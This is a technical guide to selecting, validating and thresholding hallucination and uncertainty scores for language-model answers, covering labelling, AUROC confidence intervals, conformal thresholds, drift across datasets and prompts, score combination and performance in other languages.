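Published rankings can't tell a developer which score to use, because they change too much from one dataset to the next. (With the model held fixed, Agnimo and colleagues found almost no agreement between rankings on different datasets, with a Kendall's τ of 0.09 to 0.13.) The candidates have to compete on answers from the service that will use the detector. One way to do this has six steps:

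1. Write down what counts as a wrong answer.
2. Draw a random sample of real questions and label the model's answers.
3. Split the labelled answers into three parts: one for fitting and comparing scores, one for setting the threshold, and one for the final test.
4. Compute MSP and answer length on the first part, then the candidates from both families.
5. Keep the simplest score that no other clearly beats, and set its threshold on the second part.
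6. Run the chosen score and threshold once on the third part, and record the error rate among accepted answers and the share of answers accepted.

With 1,000 labelled answers, a reasonable split is 400, 200 and 400. All answers to the same question should go into the same part, as they did in Agnimo and colleagues' tests. Otherwise a score fitted on some answers to a question can do better on the other answers than it would on a new question. To compare a trained score with an untrained one, the developer can fit the trained score on four fifths of the first part, compute both scores' AUROCs on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been held out once.

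Distances computed from one averaged vector per answer are the scores least worth including among the candidates, unless the service expects unfamiliar questions. In Agnimo and colleagues' tests, MD and RMD were each among the five worst estimators in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and RDE was among the five worst in 7.

### Labelling the answers

A definition of "wrong" can include false claims, conflicts with a supplied text, ignored instructions, and self-contradictions. Kang and colleagues also list the last two as errors. The developer has to decide how to treat refusals, which Agnimo and colleagues left out of their short-answer task.

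The sample should contain right and wrong answers in their natural proportions, because the error rate among accepted answers depends on those proportions, even though AUROC doesn't.

Labelling mistakes lower the measured AUROC of every score. If a grader flips each label at random with probability $p$, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives the result as

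$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=\mathrm{AUROC}\,(1-2p)+p$$

If right and wrong answers are equally common, flipping 10% of the labels lowers the measured AUROC from 0.80 to 0.74. If only one answer in ten is wrong, flipping 10% of the labels means that half the answers marked as wrong are really right, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.65. A service with a low error rate therefore needs especially careful labels.

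Language models used as judges also disagree with each other, and a single judge can give different labels on different runs. In the same paper, the measured performance of a score had a standard deviation of up to 0.04 with one judge. Using four judges roughly halved that deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further improvement. The paper recommends computing the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averaging the results. For code, unit tests avoid this problem because they don't need a judge.

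When Agnimo and colleagues changed the judge for long answers, the new judge marked fewer of them as hallucinated, but the comparison between estimators barely changed. A lenient judge can therefore leave the ranking of scores intact, but a threshold chosen with its labels would let through more errors than the developer intended.

### How many labels a comparison needs

Hanley and McNeil (1982) gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. For an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right answers, it is

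$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w n_r}}$$

with $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$. For 50 wrong and 150 right answers and an AUROC of 0.75, $Q_1$ is 0.600, $Q_2$ is 0.643, and the standard error is 0.043. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.67 to 0.83, which is wide enough to include most of the methods that papers rank against each other.

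The number of wrong answers matters more than the total when errors are rare. Among 200 answers, the standard error is 0.065 with 20 wrong and 0.034 with 100 wrong. The formula relies on an approximation, but *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* tested it on 40 real test sets and found that it agreed closely with a method that uses the full data, even where the curves had irregular shapes.

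The AUROCs of two scores tested on the same answers share much of their sampling error. If the sample happens to contain many easily detected errors, both AUROCs go up. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) uses the correlation between the two AUROCs to reduce the standard error of their difference.

Paired resampling does the same without a formula. A program randomly draws answers from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. It computes both AUROCs on this set, records the difference, and repeats. *pROC* describes software for comparing ROC curves that uses 2,000 repetitions by default and keeps the numbers of right and wrong answers fixed. Agnimo and colleagues use 1,000 repetitions and take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. If the data include several answers per question, the program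 should resample whole questions.

Suppose two scores have AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.74, each with a standard error of 0.043. If their sampling errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.16. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval narrows to between −0.01 and 0.09, which still includes zero.

*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* also stresses this correlation when planning a study. The table gives rough numbers of labels for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, assuming AUROCs near 0.75 and that a quarter of the answers are wrong:

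| True difference in AUROC | Labels needed, correlation 0.5 | Labels needed, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 290 | 120 |
| 0.05 | 1,170 | 470 |
| 0.03 | 3,250 | 1,300 |

Trying many candidate scores makes small samples even less reliable. If ten equally good scores are tested on the same 200 answers, and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest measured AUROC will on average be about 0.05 above that score's true AUROC. The final test therefore has to use answers that played no part in the choice.

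### Length and the correctness measure

Answer length can make an uncertainty score look better than it is, because MSP tends to give longer answers higher uncertainty and some automatic correctness measures also give them lower scores. If ROUGE-L marks "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as wrong because the reference is just "Canberra", MSP's high uncertainty counts as detecting an error, even though the answer is correct.

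Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness measures, four models and four question-answering datasets. Scores based only on answer length were competitive when correctness was measured by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when language models judged the answers. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers. Language-model judges and AlignScore agreed best with these labels. A recall version of ROUGE-L, which doesn't penalise extra words, came next, but it would accept "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" when the correct answer is "Canberra".

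Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges if the developer first checks them against human labels. They also warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty score, because the two may share mistakes. Random labelling errors pull every score's AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that correlate with one score can move it up or down the ranking.

*Addressing Pitfalls* shows how much a researcher could improve a method's apparent ranking by choosing the correctness measure that favours it. Perplexity was among the top three methods on 12.5% of the question-answering tests with labels from several judges, and on 44.4% with the correctness measure most favourable to it. For answer length, the share rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. Developers should therefore choose the correctness measure before they see any results.

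Length can also be a real sign of error, because a long response has more places to go wrong. On RAGTruth, where people marked the errors, the share of Llama 2 13B's responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. The number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than that of any of the uncertainty estimators, but its AUROC within each fifth was close to chance.

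A developer can check whether a score adds information beyond answer length by computing its AUROC separately for short and long answers. In Agnimo and colleagues' tests, MSP and CCP kept AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five length groups for Mistral 7B. For Llama 2 7B and 13B, the AUROCs fell to near or below chance, so there is little reason to use either score with those models.

### Setting the threshold

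Suppose the second part of the data contains 200 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the developer wants at most 10% errors among the answers users see. The table shows five possible thresholds. The last column gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true error rate, calculated with the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method.

| Accept if the score is at most | Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Error rate | Upper bound |
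|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| 0.4 | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| 0.6 | 120 | 12 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| 0.8 | 160 | 27 | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| 1.0 | 200 | 50 | 25.0% | 30.6% |

A threshold of 0.6 meets the target exactly in this sample, but the true error rate could easily be 15%. At a threshold of 0.4, the upper bound on the error rate is below 10%. The strictest threshold has the lowest observed error rate, but its upper bound is higher than the one at 0.4 because 40 answers are too few to rule out an error rate of 11%.

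Each bound is valid only if the developer considered a single threshold. To choose the best of five, the developer needs a 99% bound on each, which is 12.0% for the threshold of 0.4. The simplest solution is to pick 0.4 from these results and check it on the 400 test answers. If the detector accepts 160 of them and 7 are wrong, the error rate is 4.4% and the 95% upper bound is 8.1%, so it meets the target. It also withholds 60% of all answers, and the developer has to decide whether the service is still useful.

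### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any score, whatever the shape of its distribution. In a simple version, the developer wants to accept at most 10% of wrong answers. They sort the scores of the 50 wrong answers in the threshold set and accept only new answers that score below the fifth lowest. If the next wrong answer comes from the same distribution as those 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions among theirs. The chance that it falls below the fifth lowest is therefore 5/51, or 9.8%.

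A guarantee that at most about 10% of wrong answers are accepted doesn't limit the error rate among accepted answers. If 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong, about 25 of those would be accepted. A good score might also accept 400 right answers, for an error rate of 5.9%. A useless score, which treats right and wrong answers alike, would meet the same guarantee but accept only about 75 right answers, so a quarter of the answers users see would still be wrong.

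The 9.8% is also an average over possible threshold sets. With 50 wrong answers in each set, the true share of errors let through varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The figure also averages over questions, so the system could let through 2% of the errors in geography and 30% of those in medicine. The guarantee covers errors as the labels define them, and it no longer applies if the questions or the model change. Other conformal methods can limit the error rate among accepted answers, or give a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence for a single threshold set, but they also need new data to resemble the old.

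### When questions and prompts change

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* measured how far thresholds drift for 19 scores on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. None of the scores was a Mahalanobis-type distance. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues chose thresholds on 500 answers to catch a target share of the errors, then measured the share of errors those thresholds caught among 1,000 TriviaQA answers. The table shows the average gap between target and result over all targets from 0 to 100%. A gap of 0.07 means the detector missed its target by an average of 7 percentage points, in either direction.

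| Score | Llama, threshold from TriviaQA | Llama, from Google queries | Llama, from GSM8K | GPT, from TriviaQA | GPT, from Google queries | GPT, from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| SAR | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| Degree matrix | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
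| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | – | – | – |
| EigenScore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 | – | – | – |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

Most thresholds set on math word problems transferred badly to trivia. Semantic entropy and eccentricity were among the few scores whose gap stayed below 0.10 throughout. Stated confidence did badly even when the dataset stayed the same, perhaps because models tend to state a few round numbers, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

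When the threshold and test data both come from TriviaQA, gaps are typically below 0.05 for Llama, but for GPT-4o-mini only LARS achieved this, although the paper describes such gaps as typical overall. The gaps may be larger for GPT-4o-mini because a threshold for catching errors depends only on the wrong answers in the threshold data, and a better model gives fewer of them.

The researchers also changed the prompts. Adding three earlier questions and answers made little difference to most scores except AttentionScore, and one or two typing errors did little harm. An instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation lowered the PRR of many scores. It harmed probability-based scores most on GPT-4o-mini, while scores that compare sampled answers declined less. PRR measures only the ranking, so a prompt change could shift all the scores up or down without changing PRR. A developer who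 edits the system prompt should therefore check the threshold again.

For long answers, writing a question for each claim and having the model answer it afresh worked best. A claim got the maximum uncertainty score if the new answer didn't match it, and the new answer's score otherwise. Averaging over five questions per claim usually helped, but PRRs remained well below those for short trivia answers.

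### Combining several scores

Bakman and colleagues then combined all 19 scores, using 100 labelled answers to put them on a common scale. The table shows PRRs:

| Method | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average after standardising | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
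| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree on calibrated scores | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

A plain average of the scores helped on one of the four tests and hurt on both GSM8K tests, where it gave weak scores the same influence as strong ones. The linear model matched or beat the best single score every time, though by no more than 0.04. The 19 scores include LARS and SAPLMA, which need their own labelled training answers, so the total number of labels was well above 100. Computing all 19 would also take far more processing than is practical for most services. Combining MSP with one sampling score would take less, and paired resampling can show whether any gain is real.

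### Other languages

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They ran four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions about capitals, countries and official languages, and on multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU (which doesn't include Urdu). They tested semantic entropy, a version of SelfCheckGPT, and a small neural network trained on the model's internal activations, but no density-based score.

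On the questions about capitals, average accuracy was 66% lower in Urdu than in English, in relative terms. The trained detector's AUROC was 11% lower, falling from 0.79 to about 0.70. Because a useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5, this drop removed almost a third of the detector's advantage over chance. The researchers conclude that detection suffers much less than answering, but comparing the two percentages makes detection look more robust than it is, since accuracy can fall all the way to zero.

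The error rate among accepted answers can change even when AUROC is stable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 86% of the capitals right in English and about 31% in Urdu. Suppose a threshold accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in both languages. The error rate among accepted answers would be 4% in English and 39% in Urdu. Each language therefore needs its own threshold, or at least a separate test of a shared one.

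Trained detectors also need examples in each language. A version that used self-attention features and was trained only on English answers had an average AUROC of about 0.80 on capitals data in English, but only about 0.52 in Urdu. Training on all five languages raised the Urdu figure to 0.67, close to the 0.70 of a detector trained on Urdu alone.

For semantic entropy, Datta and colleagues grouped answers with a multilingual embedding model. A developer who uses an NLI model instead should check that it recognises paraphrases in the languages the service supports. Automatic labels may also be less accurate in languages other than English. Datta and colleagues' matching rule was right for more than 95% of the English answers they checked and more than 88% of those in other languages.

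### Where to start

The table gives starting points for the comparison. "Labels" refers only to labels for training the score, because every option needs labelled answers to set the threshold and run the final test.

| Access | Labels | Expected shift | Computing per question | Try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | none | new tasks | 5–10 samples | eccentricity | *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*: threshold gap of 0.069 or less |
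| Text only | none | little | no samples | stated confidence | Yaldiz and colleagues: AUROC of 0.836 on TriviaQA but 0.652 on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini |
| Token probabilities | none | little | almost none | MSP | Agnimo and colleagues: among the highest average AUROCs, but its rank varied widely |
| Token probabilities | none | new tasks | 5–10 samples | semantic entropy | *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*: threshold gap of 0.073 or less |
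| Token probabilities | from the same task | little | one small text model | LARS | Yaldiz and colleagues: AUROC of 0.852 on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini |
| Attention weights | none | little | almost none | AttentionScore, for answers based on a supplied text | Agnimo and colleagues: AUROC of 0.69 on RAGTruth with Llama 2 13B, but 0.75 for token count |
| Hidden states, token probabilities | none | unfamiliar topics among familiar ones | almost none | perplexity combined with RMD | Ren and colleagues: better than either alone on mixed summaries |
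| Hidden states, token probabilities | 408–5,000 from the same task | little | about 8% more | SATRMD+MSP, compared with SAPLMA | Vazhentsev and colleagues: best average rank on familiar tasks |
| Hidden states, token probabilities | only from other tasks | new tasks | about 5% more | MSP, then HUQ-SATRMD | Vazhentsev and colleagues: HUQ-SATRMD mostly matched MSP |
| Internal activations | some in every language | changing mix of languages | almost none | classifier trained on all the languages | Datta and colleagues: close to training on each language separately |
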